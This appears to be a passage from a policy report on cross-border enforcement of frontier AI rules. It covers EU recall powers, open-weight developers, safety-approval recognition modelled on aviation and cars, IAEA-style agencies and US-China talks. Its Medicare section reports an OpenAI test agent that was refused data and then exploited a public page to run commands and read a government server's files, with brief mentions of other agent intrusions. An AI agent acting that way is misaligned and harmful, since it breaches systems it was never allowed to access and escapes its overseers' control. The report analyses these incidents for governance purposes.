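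The Commission didn't publicly name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Chinese companies received requests too, according to the news site Arab48, which reported in October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach.

The Commission's strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could do this "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. For a company with millions of paying European customers, this is probably a more serious threat than the fine.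 The Commission doesn't seem to have issued such an order yet, so nobody knows how a major developer would respond to one.

### A developer with nothing in Europe

A company outside the EU might publish the weights of a powerful model for anyone to download, while having no staff, property or paying customers in Europe. Arab48 explains that an open licence would not exempt the company from the Act's duties on models with systemic risk. The Act would also require it to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission could write to that representative but would still have no assets to seize.

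| Step | Company selling a hosted service in the EU | Open-weight developer with nothing in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Will probably answer, to protect its European business | Can ignore the request |
| Evaluation | Must provide access to the model | The AI Office can download and test the weights without permission, but can't check the company's security or its unreleased models |
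| Corrective measure | Can retrain the model or add filters, possibly for users everywhere | Can refuse; if it does publish a safer version, old copies still work |
| Market restriction | Can switch off access in the EU | Can take down its own page, but not the copies that other people have made |
| Fine | Has European income at risk | Can refuse to pay unless authorities at home help to collect |

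The EU would still have some influence through other companies. European banks and hospitals would probably stop using a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, and large websites that do business in Europe might remove it. The Commission used a similar indirect approach on 2 December, when an EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images began to apply. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding and downloading such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The requests relied on the Digital Services Act, so the Commission didn't have to find the people who made the apps.

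Pressure on app stores and websites works best at restricting people who want a convenient, lawful product. A fraudster can download the model's weights from a site outside Europe, or copy them from an acquaintance, and run them on rented computers.

Banning a model from the European market would also do little for people in Kenya, because the developer could keep selling it there. Kenyans would benefit if the Commission instead persuaded the developer to retrain the model and the developer sold the new version everywhere. The EU's harshest measure against a model is therefore one of the least useful to people elsewhere, except to the extent that the threat of it makes the developer cooperate.

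The best precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has covered many foreign companies since 2018. According to a summary of Czerniawski (2024) in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), the GDPR and the AI Act share a "destination approach", meaning that they apply because a product or its effects arrive in the EU. Czerniawski found that regulators had persistent difficulty enforcing the GDPR outside the member states, and argues that the AI Act faces comparable limits.

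Even repeated fines may achieve little against a company with no place of business in the countries that impose them, because courts are generally reluctant to collect another state's penalties unless a treaty requires it. Clearview AI is an American company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. The French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, that the GDPR didn't apply to it, and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable.

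Clearview had much less to lose in Europe than the leading AI developers do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to Europeans, and all three have signed the EU's Code of Practice. The Clearview GDPR case is therefore a poor guide to how they would behave. It is a better guide to the behavior of a developer that gives its model away and earns its money outside Europe.

### The agent on the Medicare portal

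In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on an Australian government server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The health portal publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, mostly for researchers.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament. Somebody at OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in San Francisco), it turned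 to the Medicare portal.

The agent found that it could run commands on the server without a password by sending them through the public page for requesting statistics. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal had refused the agent some information and the agent had then chosen to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

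OpenAI began reviewing billions of agent runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. During that review, its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address that the public can use to report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened the email almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

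Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

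Marles called the harm "relatively minor", but Australia couldn't have protected the portal by banning the model or testing it before sale. OpenAI hadn't released the model, and nobody in Australia had bought or used it.

### Which rules applied, and what Australia could compel

In June 2026, Australia had no law on frontier AI development, but its ordinary criminal law included an offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. A prosecutor has to prove intention or knowledge, and an agent can't legally have either. The prosecutor would have to attribute one of them to OpenAI, which is very difficult if nobody there directed or foresaw what the agent did. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales,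 thought Australia should prosecute anyway, because OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach by disconnecting the agent from the internet.

The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

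Foreign development rules probably didn't help either. The EU's duties mostly concern models on the EU market and risks within the EU. California's law covers a large developer's internal models, but its narrow definition of a critical safety incident probably excluded this one, because nobody was hurt and the agent seems to have exploited a flaw in a server without deceiving OpenAI's controls. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to Californian officials, who had no evident duty to tell the Australian government. Kwon described OpenAI's disclosures as voluntary. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that the company had been trying to devise a standard for them.

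Australia could repair its own server, investigate and complain, but it had little power to make OpenAI do anything. Kwon appeared before the parliamentary committee because OpenAI chose to send him. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. OpenAI nevertheless promised that in future it would immediately notify those affected, and it began monitoring agents in real time during training. When an agent breached a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, the company told the state within 48 hours.

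That is a real improvement, and Australia got it without a specific law. OpenAI wants Australian customers and investments and had an interest in appearing responsible. A developer with no business in Australia, or a criminal group running an open-weight model, would not have had those reasons to send an email.

In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory standards, which it intends to introduce to parliament in 2027. The standards would bind every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia and cover security at all stages of development, so they could apply to an unreleased agent like this one. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

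A reporting duty would have removed only about a third of the delay. Australia learned of the breach 83 days after it happened and 29 days after OpenAI documented it. If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of documenting it, Australia would have learned of it 26 days sooner, but still 57 days after it happened. Detecting the breach sooner would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely, or Australia to monitor its server.

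The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if an AI model it had developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone intended the agent to break in, which answers Hattie's objection. They would still have to bring a foreign company to court and collect the fine, which is easier if the company has an Australian office. Australian security agencies also want frontier companies to train models in Australia. They hope this will protect national security and give the government "access and influence" over the leading systems.

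### Testing that depends on consent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the most experienced AI safety institutes, but developers submit unreleased models to it voluntarily. In September 2026, a law firm wrote on Mondaq that Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, and called this a first for a major model. The commentary gives no reason for the decision and quotes neither Anthropic nor AISI, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic objected to the testing, ran out of time or relied on tests of an earlier version.

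No British law required Anthropic to submit the model. AISI is good at finding dangerous capabilities, but it can look for them before a release only if the developer gives it access. A company is most likely to skip the test when it is in a hurry or expects an unwelcome result, which is when the public most needs it.

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. Most companies would probably comply, since they have rarely kept their best models out of the country for long, but slow testing could mean that British users get a model later than people elsewhere. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September that AISI be given a basis in law, and OpenAI has suggested a central role for it in a new British regime. The government had hinted at an AI bill for some time without publishing a consultation. It also declined to support a proposed ban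 on developing superintelligent AI, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

The UK's AISI can already download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and test it as thoroughly as it likes without anyone's permission, but only after the weights have been released to the public.

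## How countries could accept one another's safety approvals

A country that can't make a foreign developer submit to its tests could rely on a regulator that can. Kenya, for example, could let its hospitals use any model that a trusted foreign regulator had approved. Richer countries have reasons to coordinate too. Belfield expects governments to worry that laxer countries will undercut them. He also expects developers to object if a dozen regulators ask for slightly different information, or if different national rules force them to repeat an expensive training run.

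### Three degrees of harmonisation

Harmonisation means making countries' rules identical, or close enough that meeting one country's rules also meets the others'. A looser form is a common minimum, which every country must reach and any country may exceed. Under mutual recognition, countries keep different rules, but one country accepts another's safety approval in place of its own because it judges the two sets of rules equivalent.

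| What must match | Identical rules | Common minimum | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for covering a model | The same everywhere | Low enough to cover every model on an agreed list or above an agreed size | Can differ, but the home country must have covered the model, or there is no approval to accept |
| Test methods | The same | Any method that tests for the agreed dangers thoroughly enough | Can differ if both countries know how the results compare |
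| Pass mark | The same | At least as strict as the agreed one | Can differ if the importing country finds the foreign one strict enough |
| Incident reports | The same form and deadline | An agreed minimum of facts and a latest date | Must reach the importing country, which did no tests of its own |
| Trust in the foreign regulator | Little, if each country still runs the tests itself | Enough to believe that it applies the minimum | A great deal |

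Countries need to trust one another more when their rules are less alike. If Kenya and the United States used identical tests, a Kenyan laboratory could repeat an American test and compare the results. Under mutual recognition, Kenya wouldn't run the test, so Kenyans would depend on American officials to do it properly and to warn Kenya about any fault they found later.

It is also hard to tell from the text of two rules whether they are equivalent. Suppose country A requires a model to refuse 95% of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, while country B gives three biologists a week to try to extract dangerous help from it. The two countries run both tests on the same 20 models. Twelve models pass both, five fail both, and three pass A's test but fail B's. Every model that passed B's test also passed A's, so A could reasonably accept B's approvals. But B would have good reason not to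 accept A's approvals, because three of the 15 models that passed A's test failed B's.

Countries currently have few safety approvals to accept from one another. Californian officials don't certify a model before its release, and the EU's AI Office supervises providers without issuing them a safety certificate. China's security assessment and filing are closer to an approval, but a foreign government that accepted them would also be accepting their political tests.

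National rules would not have to be identical to make frontier AI safe to use in every country. Each importing country would need one adequate approval for every model its people widely use, and the producing countries could not make contradictory demands. Kenya, for example, could accept foreign approvals without offering anything in return, because it has no frontier developers whose models need approval abroad.

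A common minimum standard matters much more for preventing cross-border harm than recognizing one another's approvals. Kenya could accept excellent American approvals and still suffer a cyberattack from a model released under a laxer country's rules.

### How aviation regulators share the work

Aviation uses a mixture of these arrangements. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards. The American and European regulators have also brought their detailed rules close together, and they accept much of each other's work. For a new Boeing airliner, the process runs roughly as follows:

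1. The state of design certifies the aircraft type. Boeing designs its airliners in the United States, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settles which rules apply, checks the company's calculations and tests, and issues a type certificate.
2. Other countries validate that certificate. The EU's regulator, EASA, concentrates on new features and on points where European rules differ, and accepts the FAA's findings on much of the rest. Countries with few engineers may accept the certificate with very little review.
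3. The country where an airline registers an individual aircraft issues a certificate of airworthiness for it. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, other member states must honour this certificate if the standards behind it are at least as high as ICAO's minimum.
4. The state of design stays responsible for the type. When a fault appears, its regulator tells the countries where the aircraft are registered what the airlines must repair.
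5. ICAO audits the regulators. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether countries have adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for fixing problems. They don't certify aircraft themselves.

ICAO can't fine a country for poor safety oversight, but other countries can restrict its airlines. In 2015 ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Thailand's oversight, and later that year the FAA downgraded its own rating of the country. Thai airlines then couldn't start new services to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2025. Because the restriction limited trade, the Thai government had a strong commercial reason to improve its regulator.

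### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated the certificate that month. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made it much more powerful late in development without fully explaining the change to the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

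Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Foreign regulators had accepted a certificate based on an incomplete safety analysis, so airlines worldwide were flying aircraft with the same defect.

Foreign regulators then stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the EU did so a day later, while the FAA didn't ground it until 13 March. EASA also insisted on its own review of the flight controls, which went beyond Boeing's repair to MCAS, and its pilots flew their own tests in 2020. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021. Canada added a procedure that let pilots silence a distracting false alarm. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the aircraft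 until January 2023.

EASA kept the recognition arrangement but announced that it would examine later American designs more closely. It could examine them itself because it employed engineers who understood flight controls. A country without such engineers would have to rely on a foreign regulator's judgment and could only choose which regulator to trust.

A mistaken AI approval could spread even faster, because a developer can offer a hosted model in most countries on the day of its release. But a developer that kept the weights to itself could withdraw or repair the model within days, whereas US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

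### What aviation has and AI lacks

Aviation regulators can accept each other's findings partly because their tests are settled. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load its designers expect in service. Its passengers and crew must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. American and European engineers may disagree about a particular result, but they agree on what they are measuring. AI testers have no such agreement, which is partly why CAISI's results on DeepSeek's models were so different from those of Zhang and colleagues.

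An aircraft type is also a fairly fixed product, and Boeing needs approval to change the design of a wing. An AI developer may retrain a hosted model or alter its filters many times a year, and a customer can turn the same chatbot into an agent by connecting it to email and a bank account. The product approved in March may therefore be rather different from the one people use in June.

Aviation regulators have also learned a great deal from accidents. Airliners carry flight recorders, ICAO's standards call for independent investigations, and the findings lead to new rules. AI has existed in its present form for only a few years and has no comparable record. Australia learned only through an email from OpenAI that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal.

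### Cars and the problem of self-certification

The world's big markets, by contrast, never agreed on who should check cars. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a government authority approves a type of vehicle or part before sale, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the approval. The EU, Japan and many others take part.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, without asking the government for approval. The federal regulator then buys some cars, tests them, and can order a recall if they fail. A European authority therefore has no American government approval to accept, even when an American car is safe.

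California's frontier AI law resembles self-certification, since a developer judges its own models and the state may sue later. But self-certification works for cars because the standards are precise. Anyone with the right equipment can crash a car into a barrier at a given speed and measure the forces on a dummy. Whether a developer has kept a promise to "mitigate catastrophic risk" is much more open to dispute.

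In August 2025 the EU and the United States announced that they intended to accept each other's car standards. Road-safety groups objected, partly because European rules require a test of how badly the front of a car injures a pedestrian, and American rules then had no such requirement. Governments can therefore agree, for commercial reasons, to accept each other's rules without first showing that the rules are equivalent.

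Another UN agreement, from 1998, may suit AI better. Its members, which include the United States, China and the EU, write common technical regulations for vehicles, including test methods. They consider adopting these regulations at home but don't have to accept one another's approvals. This lets rival countries agree on how to test brakes, for example, even if they don't trust each other's approvals.

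### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a system close to aviation's. An international organisation would certify countries, and leave those countries to regulate the companies. The proposal works like this:

1. Governments set up an International AI Organisation and agree on minimum standards for national oversight.
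2. Each participating government puts the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator to license and supervise developers.
3. The organisation examines whether the country's laws and regulator meet the standards, and certifies the country if they do.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods if a company used AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain.
5. They can also refuse to export specialised AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. The organisation could make both trade restrictions a condition of certification.

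Belfield lists ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force as its models. The Task Force is not based on a treaty. It assesses national controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks elsewhere warier of doing business there.

The trade restrictions are the most original part of the proposal. A Vietnamese phone maker that used software from an uncertified country would have to replace it before selling to certified countries. The phone maker might press its own government to join, and the software's developer would have a reason to press its government too.

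These restrictions would be difficult to enforce, however. A customs officer can inspect a phone but can't tell which model wrote its software or planned its delivery, so certified countries would have to rely on company records. A free download doesn't pass through customs. The restrictions would therefore put pressure on governments and ordinary exporters, but almost none on a fraud gang. They could still reduce cross-border harm indirectly if they persuaded a government to supervise a developer whose models the gang would otherwise have used.

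### An agency that inspects companies

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would have more direct access to developers. The IAEA sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects facilities and helps countries use nuclear energy. The new agency would similarly write standards, monitor frontier developers and share the benefits of AI.

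Belfield starts from national rules. Governments would first require developers to give notice of very large training runs, and later to assess the risks before starting them. They would tighten security, collect reports from data centres and have independent experts test models before release. Belfield then expects the agency to develop in stages:

1. National AI safety institutes test a generation of frontier models and find out where their methods differ.
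2. The institutes build secure ways to share data, test together and divide up specialised work. If they all adopt the same procedure for a test, they have in effect created a standard.
3. At international summits, governments agree on levels of risk and on what developers must do at each level.
4. The agency monitors compliance. It begins by comparing companies' promises with their published documents and with independent findings. Later it might send coded challenges to chips, which would show whether the chips were busy without revealing what they were computing.
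5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres, perhaps checking a random sample of chips for tampering.

Trager and colleagues' plan would mainly monitor countries, while Belfield's would mainly monitor companies and data centres. Belfield describes this as a difference of degree, but it would matter if a company secretly trained a dangerous model in a well-run country. An auditor who examined that country's laws and staffing might find nothing wrong, while an inspector at the data centre might discover that thousands of chips had been used for weeks in an unreported training run.

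Belfield would give countries a reason to join by adding a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that didn't meet the agency's standards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't just stockpile them and then ignore the rules. Belfield also argues that the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one, because many steps involve only one to three companies, while each kind of nuclear equipment on the main export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

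Critics of the comparison with the IAEA say that governments don't agree on the danger of AI, that software isn't physical like uranium, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that tests will supply evidence about the danger, that training requires enormous data centres even though the finished model is only a file, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. His reply about data centres is convincing about training, but not about what happens after someone copies the finished model.

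The plan also depends on frontier training continuing to need vast amounts of computing power, which would let the agency concentrate on five to ten companies. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many small sites.

China is the hardest case. Belfield thinks Chinese membership would reduce the risk of countries undercutting each other on safety. But he expects an agency of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to chip export controls and American fears of espionage. That agency could do a lot for people who use American models, but it would do little for those who use DeepSeek or Qwen and would leave many capable open-weight models outside its standards.

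Chips may also be losing their value as an incentive for China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right about the gap, an offer of better chips could still attract China, but the United States was tightening its restrictions that month and had made no such offer.

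### Objections to harmonising now

Harmonisation can lower standards as well as raise them. If every producing country has to agree, the most reluctant one has the strongest bargaining position. If one government wants outside experts to test each model for a month and another will accept no more than a week, they may settle on a week. That is an improvement for any country that had no tests, but a loss if the stricter government cuts its own test to match. In this case, a common minimum is safer than identical rules because the stricter government can keep its month-long test.

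If several countries' approvals count equally, a developer can also apply to the most lenient one. Carmakers can already choose which EU country's authority approves a new vehicle. Aviation rules limit this choice by giving the main responsibility for approving an aircraft to its state of design, and an AI agreement could do the same by tying each developer to the country where it trains its models. A company might still move to a laxer country, but it would have to move its researchers and probably its data centres too.

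Countries with little testing capacity face a harder choice. Recognition could save them a lot of money. Kenya, for example, wouldn't have to build a laboratory to test every frontier model for help with weapons. But the countries that do the testing would also decide what counts as safe, and they might never look for bad advice in Kiswahili because their own citizens wouldn't notice it. Certification could cost countries without that capacity more. A government with no frontier developer might have to hire specialists and pass new laws just to keep exporting or to buy advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips but had no effective frontier rules when Belfield wrote, could at least afford to comply, though he mentions that they might resent it.

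The strongest objection to recognising approvals soon is probably that the tests are immature. If countries made today's refusal tests a condition of trade, developers would train their models to pass them, and officials would find it hard to replace the tests once dozens of governments had agreed on them. But waiting for perfect tests has drawbacks too. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the agency, founded in 1957, did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

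Governments could begin by accepting foreign test results without accepting the approvals based on them. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute might measure how well a model carries out cyberattacks, and Kenya, Japan and Brazil might each decide whether that level of ability was acceptable. This would work best for tests of a model's maximum abilities, because their results apply across countries better than results from tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

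### Joint testing and the 24-country assessment

The AI safety institutes have started on this work. Their network, formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Besides the ten-language test that Singapore led, its members ran a joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members had agreed on for automated testing.

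These exercises help institutes find out why their results differ, which they would need to know before relying on each other's work. They don't produce approvals. The network cannot make a developer hand over a model, and no member has to act on another member's findings. The institutes have made progress on the first two stages of Belfield's scheme, but the later stages are still proposals.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers the subject more broadly. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the project. Everyone in the writing group came from the conference or from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included employees of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent.

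The researchers looked for public evidence of 130 specific arrangements in 24 countries, such as a law requiring incident reports or a record of a joint investigation. They grouped these arrangements into 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. The top two grades meant a country had "relatively stable" arrangements.

| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
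|---|---|
| Taking part in international bodies, aligning standards and sharing test protocols | 14 of 24 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 of 24 |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | 7 of 24 |
| Recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders | Under 30%, so at most 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Controlling risky deployments | 5 of 24 |

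Governments appear to find it easier to attend meetings than to exchange warnings. The figure for recognition may even overstate how much countries accept one another's approvals, because it also covers things such as membership of general accreditation schemes, court rulings on foreign companies and cooperation between regulators. A country could score well without having accepted any other country's safety approval for a frontier model.

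The figures also depend on what governments publish, and the World Internet Conference warns that an arrangement may exist even if it found no evidence of one. France, Germany and Italy, the three EU members in the sample, all get credit for the same EU laws, and state laws can count for the United States. Only three of the 24 countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are in the lower-income groups, and Kenya isn't in the sample. The results therefore provide little information about the countries that would benefit most from relying on others.

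The assessment comes from a Chinese-led body that may have an interest in presenting China's approach favourably, but it publishes no overall scores or rankings, which would be the most obvious way to do so. Its advice is also cautious, and an American or European regulator could agree with all of it. It recommends that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, then gradually explore recognising the results. It also recommends that testers state their conditions, distinguish a model's dangerous abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards, and test again after a major update.

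The World Internet Conference's earlier report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), shows the political disagreement more clearly. It calls for a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls and "technological blockades" for making countries less willing to cooperate, whereas Belfield wants to use export controls to make countries cooperate. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. If the new organization and the institutes' network develop separate standards, developers may face two sets of tests.

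### The United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover more of the frontier than one between any other two countries. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue, but the White House preferred the term "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on that term.

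The incident channel could help with some cross-border harm. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents accidentally entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government would have an obvious way to assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. But the investor Stephen Wu asks in the same article what would count as an incident, and who would answer in each country. A stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash would concern different officials.

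Accepting each other's approvals depends more on the dialogue's work on testing. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that, shortly before the November summit, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange is the kind of first step that the World Internet Conference recommends, but it is still much less than a common minimum standard, let alone an American regulator accepting a Chinese test.

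Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly, hour-long meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and Beijing had objected. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the APEC leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*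 (2026).

The most specific outcome concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work. The agreement also has little bearing on the models that companies sell to the public. The reported outcomes didn't include a shared safety test or recognition of each other's approvals, and it isn't clear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November.

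Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the summit that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. An arrangement like the 1998 agreement on vehicles would require much less. The two governments could agree on how to measure whether a model can help design a pathogen, then test their own companies' models and set their own limits. Even this would carry some risk, because a good test of dangerous biology contains dangerous information, and a rival could learn something about carrying out cyberattacks from a good test of them. The governments might find it easier to start with methods for containing agents during tests, which both countries need and neither could easily turn into a weapon. Trump and Xi were due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

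## Developers outside the rules and the pressure to weaken them

Until governments agree on a common minimum, every national rule leaves some developers out. The sixth condition of the claim is that these developers don't undo what the rules achieve. They could do this directly, by releasing a dangerous model, or indirectly, by competing so hard that governments relax their rules.

### The least careful developer

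Suppose several developers each have some chance of causing a severe event in a given year, such as a cyberattack that shuts hospitals in many countries. If developer i's chance is p_i, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one event is:

1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

Each (1 − p_i) is the chance that one developer causes no event. The symbol ∏ means multiplying these together, which gives the chance that no developer causes one. The table applies the formula to five developers, using invented numbers.

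| Case | Four developers, each | Fifth developer | At least one event in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 64% |
| Rules bind four | 0.5% | 2% | 3.9% | 33% |
| Rules bind four, and users move to the fifth | 0.5% | 5% | 6.9% | 51% |
| Rules bind all five | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% |

Partial regulation helps here, even when it drives some users to the developer it doesn't cover. The rules would still make the world safer unless the fifth developer's chance rose to at least 7.8%, almost four times its starting value.

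But most of the remaining risk in the third case comes from the outsider. If the four regulated developers became perfectly safe, the yearly chance would fall only from 6.9% to 5%. Holding the outsider to the same standard as the other four would instead cut it to 2.5%. A government that has already regulated its own companies would therefore gain more from influencing the outsider than from tightening its rules at home.

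Real developers aren't independent. If they all share a weakness, such as a jailbreak that works on every model, severe events will tend to happen together. If each developer's own chance of an event stays the same, a year with at least one event becomes less likely, but a year with several becomes more likely. Developers also affect each other's conduct. The third case assumes that rules on four developers make the fifth more dangerous, but if the four published their safety methods, the fifth might copy them.

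The chance that a developer outside the rules will cause a catastrophe depends on how capable its model is as well as how the developer behaves. A reckless company with a weak model adds little to the total risk.

### Koonin's three objections

Koonin, a physicist and former senior official at the US Department of Energy, gives three reasons why rules can't control frontier development worldwide. The first is that compliance is hard to verify. Nuclear weapons programmes need enrichment plants and reactors, which satellites can detect and inspectors can visit. Biological weapons need far fewer facilities, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government that vaccinated its own people before an attack would leave traces. Koonin argues that an AI programme has no comparable signs, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting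 the weather, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds. He adds that AI is weakening the checks on biological weapons, since it can help design sequences that the screening wouldn't recognise.

He thinks a determined actor needs only a credit card and a cloud account. Those are enough to run or alter a model, but far from enough to train a frontier model. A single chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 7,900 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. His example of an undetectable training run is a 70-billion-parameter model, a small fraction of the size of the largest open-weight models. He also describes frontier development as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, but Microsoft found only seven countries with a model among the top 200.

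His point about copying is much stronger, because even if inspectors might find a giant data centre, they can't find every laptop and rented server that holds a downloaded model.

Koonin's second reason is self-interest. Countries keep agreements that require little sacrifice but abandon more demanding ones, as he thinks they have done with limits on greenhouse gases. He expects an even greater temptation to cheat on AI rules, because AI brings military as well as economic power. Open societies would comply visibly, while authoritarian ones could choose whether to comply, so the rules would end up restraining only the more trustworthy side.

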